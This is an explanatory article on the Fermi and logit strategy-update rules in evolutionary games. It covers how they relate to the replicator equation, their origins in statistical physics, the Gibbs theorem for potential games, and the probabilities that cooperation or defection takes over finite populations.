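# The Fermi and logit update rules in evolutionary games, and how noise changes which strategy wins

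## What do the Fermi and logit rules say, and to which games are they applied?

The Fermi rule and the logit rule are two formulas for how players change strategy in an evolutionary game. In such a game, each player in a population earns payoffs that depend on what the others play, and keeps the same strategy between occasional chances to switch. Both formulas turn a difference in payoff into a probability of switching. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, near one half when the payoffs are close and near 0 or 1 when they are far apart, and a single number sets how steep the curve is. Biologists, physicists and economists use these formulas, often to find out when cooperation can survive among players who would each do better by defecting.

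John Maynard Smith and George Price started evolutionary game theory in the 1970s by treating payoff as reproductive success. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish this genetic reading, in which players inherit their strategies and a "switch" is a death followed by a birth, from a cultural one, in which people watch each other and copy what seems to work. Much of the mathematics is the same for both. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives each player an alarm clock that rings at random moments. The player keeps its strategy until the clock rings, then revises it based only on present payoffs. An update rule specifies how the player makes that revision.

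### The three games

Most work on these rules concerns games with two strategies, cooperate and defect. A player earns R when both cooperate, S for cooperating against a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator, and P when both defect. The order of these four payoffs determines the type of game. The rankings below come from *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006), and the numerical examples come from *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009).

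| Game | Ranking | Example (R, S, T, P) | Prediction of the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Everyone ends up defecting |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 6, 1, 5, 2 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on whether cooperators start above or below one half |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 3, 1, 5, 0 | A stable mix with one third cooperators |

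In the prisoner's dilemma, two arrested suspects can each stay silent (cooperate) or incriminate the other (defect). A defector scores 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against another defector, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each does best by making the same choice as the other. In the snowdrift game, snow blocks a road with a driver stuck on each side. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so each does best by making the opposite choice to the other. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove.

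The last column of the table comes from the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. In this equation a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. With x for the share of cooperators, and with every player equally likely to meet every other (a well-mixed population), the equation is

ẋ = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), where π_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and π_D = Tx + P(1 − x).

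The share stops moving when one strategy is gone, or when cooperators and defectors earn the same. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

x* = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P).

In the snowdrift example x* is 1/3. Cooperators earn more than defectors and increase when their share is below 1/3, and they earn less and decrease when it is above, so the mix is stable. In the stag-hunt example x* is 1/2 and is unstable. A population that starts slightly above 1/2 moves to full cooperation, and one that starts slightly below moves to full defection. In the prisoner's dilemma example the formula gives −1, which is not a possible share, so there is no mixed equilibrium and the population moves to full defection.

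Nearly everything in the field is compared with these predictions, but they rest on assumptions that models often violate. Roca and colleagues list four: the population is infinitely large, players meet at random or all play against all, there are no mutations, and the change in the population is linear in the payoff difference. Finite populations violate the first assumption, and networks violate the second. The Fermi rule violates the assumption of linearity, even in a large population where everyone meets everyone.

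### The Fermi rule

One revision under the Fermi rule, as Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, set it out for a well-mixed population, runs like this:

1. Chance picks a player, the focal player.
2. Chance picks a second player as a possible model. On a network this would be one of the focal player's neighbours.
3. The focal player compares the payoff the model has earned with its own.
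4. It copies the model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_model − π_own)]), and otherwise keeps its own.

The parameter β, which multiplies the payoff difference, is the selection strength. Many physicists instead divide the payoff difference by the noise K = 1/β, which they think of as a temperature because the curve comes from statistical physics. Foster and colleagues call β the choice intensity, Traulsen and colleagues call it the intensity of selection, and Sandholm writes the noise as η.

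Suppose the payoffs of the two players differ by exactly 1.

| β | K | Chance of copying a model who earned 1 more | Chance of copying a model who earned 1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

At β = 0.1 the payoffs barely move the chance of copying away from one half, while at β = 10 a player almost never copies someone who did worse. The two chances in each row add up to 1, and two players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time at any β. At β = 0 the chance is one half whatever the payoffs, so the population changes only by luck, which biologists call neutral drift. As β grows without limit, the curve approaches a step. In that limit, as Traulsen and Hauert point out, only the order of the payoffs matters, so an advantage of a thousandth has the same effect as an advantage of a thousand.

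Only the payoff difference matters, so adding the same amount to both players' payoffs changes nothing. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β or K means little without the payoffs.

How far does this curve take the population away from the replicator equation? For two strategies in a very large well-mixed population, not far. Traulsen and colleagues show that the share of cooperators then follows

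ẋ = x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2].

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same sign as the quantity inside it and is zero only where that quantity is zero. The population therefore moves in the same direction as under the replicator equation and stops at the same points, though its speed differs. The predictions in the table of games hold for any β above zero. Under this rule, selection strength can change where a two-strategy game ends up only in a finite population or on a network.

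### The logit rule

A player revising under the logit rule needs no model. It works out what each available strategy would earn it against the others' current play, and then picks strategy i with probability

exp(βπ_i)/[exp(βπ_1) + exp(βπ_2) + … + exp(βπ_n)].

If three strategies have payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, a player with β = 1 picks them with probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At β = 0, each has a probability of one third. When β is very large, the player almost always picks the strategy with the highest payoff, provided, as Sandholm notes, that the second-highest payoff is not too close to the highest.

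With only two strategies, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βπ_1) leaves

1/(1 + exp[−β(π_1 − π_2)]),

which is the Fermi formula, symbol for symbol. This coincidence causes a good deal of confusion, because the payoffs in the two formulas belong to different people. Under the Fermi rule, one payoff is the player's own and the other is what somebody else earned. Under the logit rule both are the player's own: what it would earn by cooperating and what it would earn by defecting, with everyone else standing still.

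In a large well-mixed population the two comparisons nearly agree, since a cooperator who switched would earn about what the present defectors earn. On a network they can favour opposite strategies. For example, players on a square grid might play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 against their four neighbours. Suppose a defector has three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour, whose other three neighbours all cooperate. The defector earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the cooperator earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9. Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, a defector who compares itself with this cooperator copies it with probability 0.731. Under the logit rule the same defector compares its 8 with the 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 it would earn by cooperating, and it cooperates with probability 0.007. The results differ because the cooperator's payoff depends on its three cooperating neighbours,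 which the defector would not gain by copying its strategy.

Imitation can lower a player's own payoff even without a network. Suppose four players each choose whether to put 1 into a pot, which is then multiplied by five and shared equally among all four. Each contribution returns 1.25 to the player who makes it, so contributing raises that player's payoff whatever the others do. If three players contribute, each of them nets 2.75 and the free-rider gets 3.75. A contributor who compares itself with the free-rider sees a gap of 1 and, at β = 1, copies the free-rider with probability 0.731. If it does, its own payoff falls from 2.75 to 2.5. The gap is 1 whatever the multiplier, because all four share the pot equally.

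Foster and colleagues prove that if all defectors earn more than all cooperators in every mixed state, and random mutation favours neither strategy, then the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half under the Fermi rule. The same limit holds for a wider class of rules, which they call extrinsic, in which players consider the payoffs of others. The share can exceed one half under intrinsic rules, in which a player weighs its own possible payoffs or its own aspirations. The theorem covers games in which cooperating is in each player's own interest, as with the fivefold pot, and in those games copying is clearly what keeps cooperation low. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays the individual more, so a player using an intrinsic rule has no selfish reason to cooperate either.

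### A population of cooperators only

The rules differ most when everyone plays the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a population of cooperators never changes under the Fermi rule, whatever the value of β, because each player has only other cooperators to copy. Defecting would earn a player 5 instead of 3, but there is no defector to copy.

Under the logit rule, the first player to revise compares a payoff of 5 from defecting with 3 from cooperating. It defects with probability 0.55 at β = 0.1, with probability 0.88 at β = 1, and almost certainly at β = 10. In the stag hunt, a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 instead of 6, but a logit player still defects with probability 0.269 at β = 1. So the logit rule leads out of universal cooperation in both games, although in the stag hunt it does so only because of noise. Noise in the Fermi rule can never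 do this, because however high K is, an imitator can only err by copying the wrong player or failing to copy the right one.

Fermi-type rules are imitative, meaning that they can spread only strategies that somebody already plays, while logit-type rules are innovative, meaning that they can introduce strategies that nobody plays. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls uniform populations "absorbing states" of imitation, because a finite population eventually reaches one and stays there, although this may take extremely long in a large population. To let an imitating population leave such a state, modellers usually add random mutation at a small rate, which they choose separately from β.

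Innovation also requires more knowledge than imitation. An imitator only has to see one other player's strategy and payoff, while a logit player must know all its options and work out what each would earn against the others' current behaviour. *Evolutionary games on graphs* acknowledges that such knowledge may be unrealistic in complicated situations, which is one reason not to call the logit rule the more sensible of the two.

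Even in a very large population, the logit rule settles at a different share of cooperators than the replicator equation does. The share moves towards the probability that a revising player would choose to cooperate, and stops changing when the two are equal. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and β = 1, this happens at about 23% cooperators. Cooperation persists because revising players sometimes choose the strategy with the lower payoff, and at this point they switch to cooperation as often as they switch to defection. Raising β shrinks the share of cooperators towards zero.

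### Two meanings of "pairwise comparison"

Traulsen and colleagues called their version of Fermi imitation "pairwise comparison". In this version, two randomly chosen players compare payoffs, and one may adopt the other's strategy. Physicists and biologists kept using the name. Traulsen and Hauert apply it more broadly to any process with a focal individual and a role model, including one in which the probability of imitation is linear in the payoff difference, but the Fermi function is the usual choice.

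Economists use "pairwise comparison" to mean a comparison of two strategies, whereas biologists use it to mean a comparison of two players. In *Pairwise Comparison Dynamics and Evolutionary Foundations for Nash Equilibrium*, Sandholm (2009) defines dynamics in which a player revising their strategy draws a candidate at random and switches to it, with some positive probability, if and only if it has a higher payoff than their current strategy. The candidate may be a strategy that no one currently uses, which makes the rule innovative. Unlike the Fermi rule, it never leads a player to switch to a strategy with a lower payoff. The best-known example is the Smith dynamic, in which the switching rate is proportional to the gain in payoff.

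*The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stella and Bauso, 2021) uses "pairwise comparison" in the economists' sense and compares the resulting dynamic with the replicator equation, in the same prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The replicator equation becomes ẋ = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), and the pairwise comparison equation becomes ẋ = −x(1 + x). When everyone cooperates (x = 1), the replicator equation gives ẋ = 0, so the population doesn't change, and it wouldn't change under "pairwise comparison" in the Fermi sense either. The paper's pairwise comparison equation gives ẋ = −2, so the share of cooperators starts to fall immediately.

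Introspection dynamics is a hybrid of the two rules. In *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022), a player draws an alternative action at random, works out what that action would have earned against the opponent's choice, and adopts it with a probability given by the Fermi function. Unlike in the Fermi rule, both payoffs are the player's own. With two strategies, there is only one alternative to draw, so introspection is identical to the logit rule. With more than two, the rules differ because the logit player weighs all its options at once. Identifying a rule therefore requires knowing whose payoffs it uses and whether players can choose a strategy that nobody plays, because the rule's name and the shape of its curve are not enough.

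### The other update rules

Four more rules serve as points of comparison for the Fermi and logit rules.

Under the **replicator rule**, also known as proportional imitation, a player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large well-mixed population this reproduces the replicator equation, up to a rescaling of time, so Roca and colleagues treat it as the proper baseline for measuring how a network affects a game.

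Under **unconditional imitation**, which is deterministic, a player copies the highest earner in its neighbourhood if that neighbour earned more than the player did.

Under **best response**, a player switches to the strategy that has the highest payoff against the others' current play. The logit rule is a noisy version of best response and approaches it as β grows.

In the **Moran process**, which comes from population genetics, a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a player chosen at random.

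| Rule | What decides a revision | Can lead to a strategy that pays less? | Can bring in an absent strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | Own payoff against one random player's | Yes | No |
| Logit | Own payoff from every strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Replicator rule | Own payoff against one random neighbour's | Yes | No |
| Unconditional imitation | Own payoff against those of all neighbours | Yes | No |
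| Best response | Own payoff from every strategy | No | Yes |
| Economists' pairwise comparison | Own payoff from one random alternative | No | Yes |
| Moran process | Everyone's fitness | Yes | No |

The third column concerns the reviser's own payoff when no one else changes strategy. Even the two rules that allow copying only from someone with a higher payoff can lower the copier's payoff. For example, the defector on the grid would copy its neighbour under either rule if the chance arose, and its payoff would drop from 8 to 3.

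## Where does the formula come from, and how far does the comparison with physics hold?

The S-shaped curve is older than evolutionary game theory. Physicists derived it in the 1920s for electrons and used it again in the 1960s for magnets, while psychologists and economists arrived at it separately by studying choice. Most of the physics also applies to games under the logit rule, but very little of it applies under Fermi imitation, although the formula looks the same.

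### Electrons and magnets

In 1926 Enrico Fermi and Paul Dirac independently worked out how electrons spread over the states open to them. A state of energy E holds an electron with probability

1/(1 + exp[(E − μ)/T]),

where T is the temperature in units of energy and μ is a reference energy, the chemical potential. States well below μ are nearly always full and states well above it nearly always empty. The temperature sets how gradual the change is. The curve has this shape because each state is either empty or full. In anything that exchanges heat with its surroundings, a condition has a probability proportional to exp(−energy/T), and with only two conditions that proportion reduces to an S-curve. The "Fermi" in "Fermi rule" refers to this curve and to nothing else about electrons.

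A closer ancestor of the update rules is the Ising model of magnetism. Atoms sit on a lattice, and each has a spin σ that points up (+1) or down (−1). The energy of the whole arrangement is

E = −J Σ σ_x σ_y − H Σ σ_x,

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs. If the coupling J is positive, neighbours have less energy when they point the same way. The magnetic field H favours one direction for every spin.

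Szabó and Borsos (2015) point out in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* that the Ising model has no dynamics of its own, so any arrangement of spins would last for ever. Roy Glauber added dynamics in *Time-Dependent Statistics of the Ising Model* (1963) by supposing that a heat reservoir makes the spins flip at random. Holley (1974), in *Recent Results on the Stochastic Ising Model*, describes this as a piece of iron in a heat bath. In the version used in evolutionary game theory, a randomly chosen spin flips with probability 1/(1 + exp[ΔE/K]), where ΔE is the energy that the flip would add. Take J = 1, no field, and an upward spin with three neighbours up and one down. Flipping it adds 4 to the energy, so at K = 2 it flips with probability 0.119 when chosen. If it flips and is chosen again before its neighbours change, it flips back with probability 0.881.

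Glauber wanted a rule that would lead to the equilibrium physicists already knew, the Gibbs (or Boltzmann) distribution, in which each arrangement has a probability proportional to exp(−E/K). A rule does this if the probability of a flip, divided by the probability of the reverse flip, equals exp(−ΔE/K). Many rules meet this condition. The Metropolis algorithm, which a group at Los Alamos devised in the 1950s, accepts every change that lowers the energy and accepts any other with probability exp(−ΔE/K). For the spin above, it gives flip probabilities of 0.135 and 1, which have the same ratio as Glauber's 0.119 and 0.881. Szabó and Borsos list both rules among those that lead to the Gibbs distribution. So even for magnets the S-curve is a convenient choice, and physics alone gives no reason to think that people follow it.

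### Choosing between payoffs with errors

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the formula a different foundation in 1959. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. The logit rule is the case where the weight is exp(βπ), but Luce's assumption does not imply that the weight is exponential in the payoff.

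Random errors do explain it, and the economist Daniel McFadden built his analysis of choice on them in the 1970s. Suppose that option i seems to be worth π_i + ε_i, that the errors ε are independent, and that each falls below a value e with probability exp(−exp[−βe]). This is an extreme-value distribution, so named because it approximates the largest of many random draws. The player simply picks whichever option seems best. If the error on option i is e, then i wins provided that the error on every other option j is below e + π_i − π_j. Multiplying those probabilities together, averaging over e and substituting t = exp(−βe) gives

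P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−At) dt = 1/A, where A = Σ_j exp[β(π_j − π_i)].

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/A by exp(βπ_i) turns it into the logit rule.

Here β measures how tightly the errors cluster. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 a player typically misjudges each payoff by a little more than one unit.

This derivation requires neither a heat bath nor equilibrium, and it also works for imitation. If a player misjudges both its own payoff and another player's by independent errors of this kind, and copies the other player whenever that player seems to have earned more, then it copies with exactly the Fermi probability. This is probably the best argument for the Fermi rule as a description of behaviour, but it depends on the errors having one particular distribution. Normally distributed errors would produce a curve that looks almost the same, but the odds would no longer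 be exactly exponential in the payoff difference, which is a condition of the central theorem about the logit rule.

### How the formula reached games

Economists had borrowed from statistical physics before they applied it to strategy revision. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, trace the use of random fields in economics to Hans Föllmer in 1974, but they credit the economist Lawrence Blume with recognising that a Gibbs distribution can describe players who choose by the logit rule. Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993) places players on a lattice, where each plays only against its neighbours. He took the lattice, the random updates and the Gibbs distribution from physics. The economic part of the model is the players' behaviour, which is usually, but not always, the best response to their neighbours' current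 play. He used the model to study which of several equilibria a population would settle on. In a sequel, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), he removed the noise, and the population could then get stuck in many states.

Five years later, the physicists Szabó and Tőke (1998) arrived at the same curve in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, without citing Blume or Glauber. They started from a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which all players on a grid simultaneously copy the highest earner nearby. Szabó and Tőke kept the grid and the copying, but had one random player at a time compare itself with one random neighbour. They also replaced the strict comparison with the Fermi function, adding K "to permit irrational choices". They said they chose the new rule because it suited an approximation method that had worked well for cellular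 automata and for gases on a lattice.

In 2006, Traulsen and colleagues applied the rule to finite well-mixed populations instead of a grid. They cite Blume as well as Szabó and Tőke for the Fermi function, although players in Blume's model compare the payoffs of their own options, while those in Szabó and Tőke's copy a neighbour. Traulsen and colleagues took their question from earlier work on the Moran process, in which Nowak and others had calculated how likely a strategy is to take over a finite population. That work also had a parameter for the intensity of selection, but it reached its maximum when fitness consisted entirely of payoff. β has no upper limit, so a single model can range from pure drift to strict copying of the higher earner.

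The exponential form also helped, because under the Fermi rule the probability of losing a cooperator divided by the probability of gaining one is exactly exp[−β(π_C − π_D)]. This simple ratio made a closed formula for takeover possible. Roca and colleagues similarly say the rule is popular because it is easy to analyse. Neither they nor Szabó and Tőke adopted it because of evidence about how people behave.

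### The Gibbs theorem for the logit rule

Unlike a magnet, a game does not in general have an energy, but some games have a function that can take its place, called a potential. The potential Φ assigns a number to every state of the population (a complete list of who plays what). When only one player switches strategy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 has a potential, Φ. Start with two defectors and set Φ = 0. If one switches to cooperation, its payoff drops from 1 to 0, so Φ = −1. If the other then switches too, its payoff drops from 5 to 3, so Φ = −3. Switching in the other order gives the same values, so they are consistent. In the general test, due to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, two players switch in turn and then switch back in turn. A potential exists if the movers' gains add up to zero around every such loop.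 In a symmetric game with two strategies, the gains are S − P, R − T, T − R and P − S, which add up to zero whatever the payoffs are. On a network, the potentials of all the links add up to the potential of the whole population.

Now let one player at a time revise by the logit rule. Let s be a state, and let s′ be the same state except that player x has switched. To get from s to s′, chance must pick x out of the N players, and x must then pick its new strategy:

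P(s → s′) = (1/N) × exp[βπ_x(s′)]/D,

where D is the sum of exp(βπ_x) over all the strategies open to x. The reverse move has the same N and the same D, because nobody else has moved in the meantime. Dividing one by the other leaves

P(s → s′)/P(s′ → s) = exp(β[π_x(s′) − π_x(s)]) = exp(β[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]).

This is Glauber's condition, with −Φ as the energy and 1/β as the temperature. It follows that if each state has probability

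p(s) = exp[βΦ(s)]/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, then

p(s)P(s → s′) = p(s′)P(s′ → s).

Physicists call this equality detailed balance. For every pair of states, the population moves from s to s′ as often as it moves back, so the distribution stays the same. The Gibbs distribution is the only one that stays the same, because a logit player may pick any strategy, so the population can get from any state to any other. The population's long-run distribution is therefore the Gibbs distribution, wherever it starts.

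For the two players in the prisoner's dilemma at β = 1, the weights exp(βΦ) are 1 for mutual defection, 0.368 for each of the two mixed pairs and 0.050 for mutual cooperation. Dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities 0.560, 0.206, 0.206 and 0.028. With these probabilities, the flows between states balance. For example, under mutual defection, the first player is picked with probability ½ and then switches to cooperation with probability 0.269, so the flow is 0.560 × ½ × 0.269 = 0.075 per revision. The flow back is 0.206 × ½ × 0.731, which is also 0.075.

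*Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) describes logit revision in a potential game and Glauber's spin flips as two ways of looking at the same process. This requires players to revise one at a time. If several revised at once, D would differ between a move and its reverse and would not cancel. The game must also have a potential, and many games with three or more strategies do not. In *The role of mixed strategies in spatial evolutionary games*, Szabó and Hódsági (2016) give the condition for a three-strategy game to have one. If A_ij is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, then A₁₂ − A₂₁ + A₂₃ − A₃₂ + A₃₁ − A₁₃ must be zero. In rock–paper–scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the sum is 6 or −6, depending on how one numbers the strategies. Logit revision in that game still has a long-run distribution, but it does not have the form exp(βΦ).

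### A two-strategy game as a magnet

Two strategies fit the two directions of a spin. Let σ be +1 for a cooperator and −1 for a defector. The potential of a linked pair takes only three values, since the two mixed pairs share one, so the expression

Φ = Jσσ′ + h(σ + σ′) + constant

can always match them. Mutual cooperation has a potential of J + 2h plus the constant, a mixed pair −J plus the constant, and mutual defection J − 2h plus the constant. From the payoffs, these three values must also equal S − P + R − T, S − P and 0. Solving for the two unknowns gives

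J = (R − S − T + P)/4 and h = (R + S − T − P)/4.

On a lattice where everyone has z neighbours, the field on each player is zh. Szabó and Borsos derive the same mapping, with the opposite sign for the field because they assign +1 to defectors. For the example payoffs used so far, and for the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c to give the other player b, the values are:

| Game | R, S, T, P | Coupling J | Field per link h |
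|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | −1/4 | −3/4 |
| Stag hunt | 6, 1, 5, 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Snowdrift | 3, 1, 5, 0 | −3/4 | −1/4 |
| Donation game | b − c, −c, b, 0 | 0 | −c/2 |

When J is positive, players gain by matching their neighbours, much as neighbouring spins align in a ferromagnet such as iron. When it is negative, they gain by differing, as in an antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. A negative h favours defection. In this particular stag hunt h is zero, so there is no field, and on a square lattice this is the case that Lars Onsager solved exactly in the 1940s. In the donation game J is zero, so a logit player's choice does not depend on its neighbours.

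Counting payoffs directly gives the same result as the magnet formula. The defector on the square grid with one cooperating neighbour would go from 8 to 3 by cooperating, a change of −5. In the magnet, flipping a spin from −1 to +1 changes Φ by 2 × [J × (sum of the neighbours' spins) + total field], which is 2 × [(−1/4)(−2) + 4(−3/4)] = −5.

Even under the logit rule, the potential does not measure how well the players are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn a total of 6 and two defectors earn only 2, but mutual cooperation has the lowest potential and mutual defection the highest. Szabó and Borsos note that the average payoff generally has no counterpart in the physics of solids. They also restrict the analogy to systems at a fixed temperature, because the first and second laws of thermodynamics have no meaning in a model whose energy fluctuates as it exchanges heat with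 a reservoir.

### Why imitation has no Gibbs distribution

Suppose the same two players instead use the Fermi rule at β = 1, and start as a mixed pair, with one cooperating and earning 0 and the other defecting and earning 5. Eventually one copies the other, and after that nothing changes. Both end up defecting with probability 0.993 and cooperating with probability 0.007. If both start as cooperators, they cooperate forever. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the start and is never a mixed pair, whereas under the logit rule the players form a mixed pair 41% of the time, whatever the start.

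Detailed balance fails here because the players can enter a uniform state but cannot leave it. On a lattice, some moves are one-way even while both strategies survive. For example, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours can become a defector, but it cannot change back while all four still defect.

Adding a little mutation gives the population a single long-run distribution but does not restore detailed balance, because the process still fails a test due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The test, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* uses in its proof of the Gibbs theorem, requires that the probabilities of the moves around any closed loop of states have the same product in both directions.

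In a prisoner's dilemma on a large ring, each player has two neighbours. In this example, β = 1, mutations are rare, and two adjacent players have only cooperators near them on the left and only defectors near them on the right. Starting from both defecting, the left player can switch to cooperation first, then the right, and they can return to defection in the same order. Alternatively, the right player can go first each time. Each route needs exactly one mutation, so the mutation rate cancels when the routes are compared. With the game's payoffs, the product of the transition probabilities is about five times larger when the left player goes first, so no energy function can give the long-run distribution through detailed balance.

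In a well-mixed population with two strategies and mutation, detailed balance always holds. This is because the number of cooperators can change only by one at a time, so the possible states form no loops. But the function that takes the place of energy depends on the mutation rate and changes shape with β, whereas the potential of a game depends only on the payoffs.

Fermi imitation on a network has no potential because a potential tracks the change in the mover's own payoff, while an imitator acts on the gap between its payoff and a neighbour's. The defector on the grid earns 1 less than its cooperating neighbour, but copying that neighbour would lower the potential by 5. *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2010) includes a form of imitation that avoids this fault, in which a player finds a strategy by meeting a neighbour who uses it but then considers what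 it would itself earn with it. Even under this rule, a population in which everyone uses the same strategy can never change, because there is no other strategy to copy.

Under Fermi imitation, "temperature" is only a name for unreliable copying. Still, Traulsen and colleagues suggest that random variation in payoffs might act like a change in temperature, which makes sense if K measures how poorly copying follows average payoffs. Physics also has tools for such systems, but they come from the study of processes without an equilibrium. Szabó and Tőke found that the way cooperators die out on their grid resembles directed percolation, a model of things that spread and can disappear for good, rather than the behavior of magnets.

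The two rules also gave different results when Szabó and Hódsági simulated them on a square lattice, with a third strategy that cooperates with a fixed probability. In snowdrift games with little noise, logit players settled into a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors, and the third strategy almost disappeared, as the potential predicts. Under Fermi imitation, the third strategy dominated. The payoffs in one example, R = 1, S = 0.6, T = 1.3 and P = 0, show why imitators cannot maintain a checkerboard. Each cooperator earns 2.4 from its four defecting neighbours, and each of those defectors earns 5.2. When noise is low, a cooperator that compares itself with any neighbour will therefore almost certainly copy it, and its payoff then falls to zero.

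## How does selection strength decide which strategy takes over a mixed population?

Without mutation, a finite population of Fermi imitators always ends up with everybody cooperating or everybody defecting. Selection strength affects each strategy's probability of taking over, which biologists call its fixation probability. Traulsen and colleagues found a formula for this probability under the Fermi rule that works for any β and any starting mix.

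### From a single revision to a takeover

Suppose that j of the N players cooperate, and that everyone plays everyone else once and adds up the payoffs. A cooperator meets j − 1 other cooperators and N − j defectors. A defector meets j cooperators and N − j − 1 other defectors. So

π_C = (j − 1)R + (N − j)S and π_D = jT + (N − j − 1)P.

For the number of cooperators to rise by one, chance has to pick a defector as the focal player and a cooperator as the model, and the defector then has to copy. The probability of all three is

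p⁺ = (N − j)/N × j/N × 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_C − π_D)]).

The number falls by one when a cooperator copies a defector, which has probability

p⁻ = j/N × (N − j)/N × 1/(1 + exp[β(π_C − π_D)]).

Otherwise nothing changes. When one probability is divided by the other, the chances of picking the two players cancel, which leaves

p⁻/p⁺ = exp[−β(π_C − π_D)].

The takeover probability depends on this ratio alone. How often cooperators and defectors meet affects only how long the takeover takes. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, mention a version of the process in which either of the two players may switch after a comparison. This doubles both p⁺ and p⁻ and halves the waiting times, but the ratio and the takeover probability stay the same.

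Inserting the payoffs gives

π_C − π_D = 2uj + 2v, where 2u = R − S − T + P and 2v = N(S − P) − (R − P).

The payoff gap between cooperators and defectors is therefore linear in j. Its slope, 2u, is four times the coupling J from the magnet comparison, so it is positive in a stag hunt and negative in a snowdrift game.

Now let φ_j be the probability that cooperators take over when there are j of them. After one revision there are j + 1, j − 1 or still j cooperators, so φ_j must be an average over those three cases:

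φ_j = p⁺φ_{j+1} + p⁻φ_{j−1} + (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)φ_j.

Rearranging this gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = (p⁻/p⁺)(φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

The first cooperator raises the probability of a takeover from 0 to φ_1. Each further cooperator raises it by p⁻/p⁺ times as much as the one before did. After i such steps, the increase is φ_1 multiplied by i ratios. Each ratio is an exponential, so multiplying them amounts to adding up payoff differences, and the product is

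w_i = exp[−βi(i + 1)u − 2βiv].

The increases must add up to 1, because N cooperators have already taken over. This determines φ_1, and the probability of a takeover from k cooperators is

φ_k = (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_{k−1})/(w_0 + w_1 + … + w_{N−1}).

The formula is exact. At β = 0 every w_i equals 1, so φ_k is k/N, and five cooperators in a population of twenty take over with probability 1/4.

In some games u is zero, so that the gap between cooperators and defectors is the same whatever the mix. The sums are then geometric series, and

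φ_k = (exp[−2βvk] − 1)/(exp[−2βvN] − 1).

Population geneticists have the same formula for a mutant with a fixed relative fitness, here exp(2βv). For other games, Traulsen and colleagues replace the sums with integrals, which gives

φ_k ≈ (erf[ξ_k] − erf[ξ_0])/(erf[ξ_N] − erf[ξ_0]), with ξ_k = √(β/u) (ku + v).

The error function, erf(x) = (2/√π)∫₀ˣ exp(−y²)dy, measures the area under a bell curve. If u is negative, ξ_k is imaginary, but the imaginary units cancel in the fraction. The approximation is already good at N = 20, and its error shrinks as 1/N².

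### Three games among twenty players

Traulsen and colleagues tried the formula on three games with N = 20, giving the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4 to different outcomes in each. In the order R, S, T, P, the payoffs are 3, 1, 4, 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 4, 1, 3, 2 in the stag hunt and 3, 2, 4, 1 in the snowdrift game. They also simulated the process 10,000 times for each starting mix, and the results agreed closely with the formula. The exact sum gives these probabilities that cooperators take over:

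| Game | Cooperators at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000008 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Stag hunt | 11 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stag hunt | 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Snowdrift | 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
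| Snowdrift | 15 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

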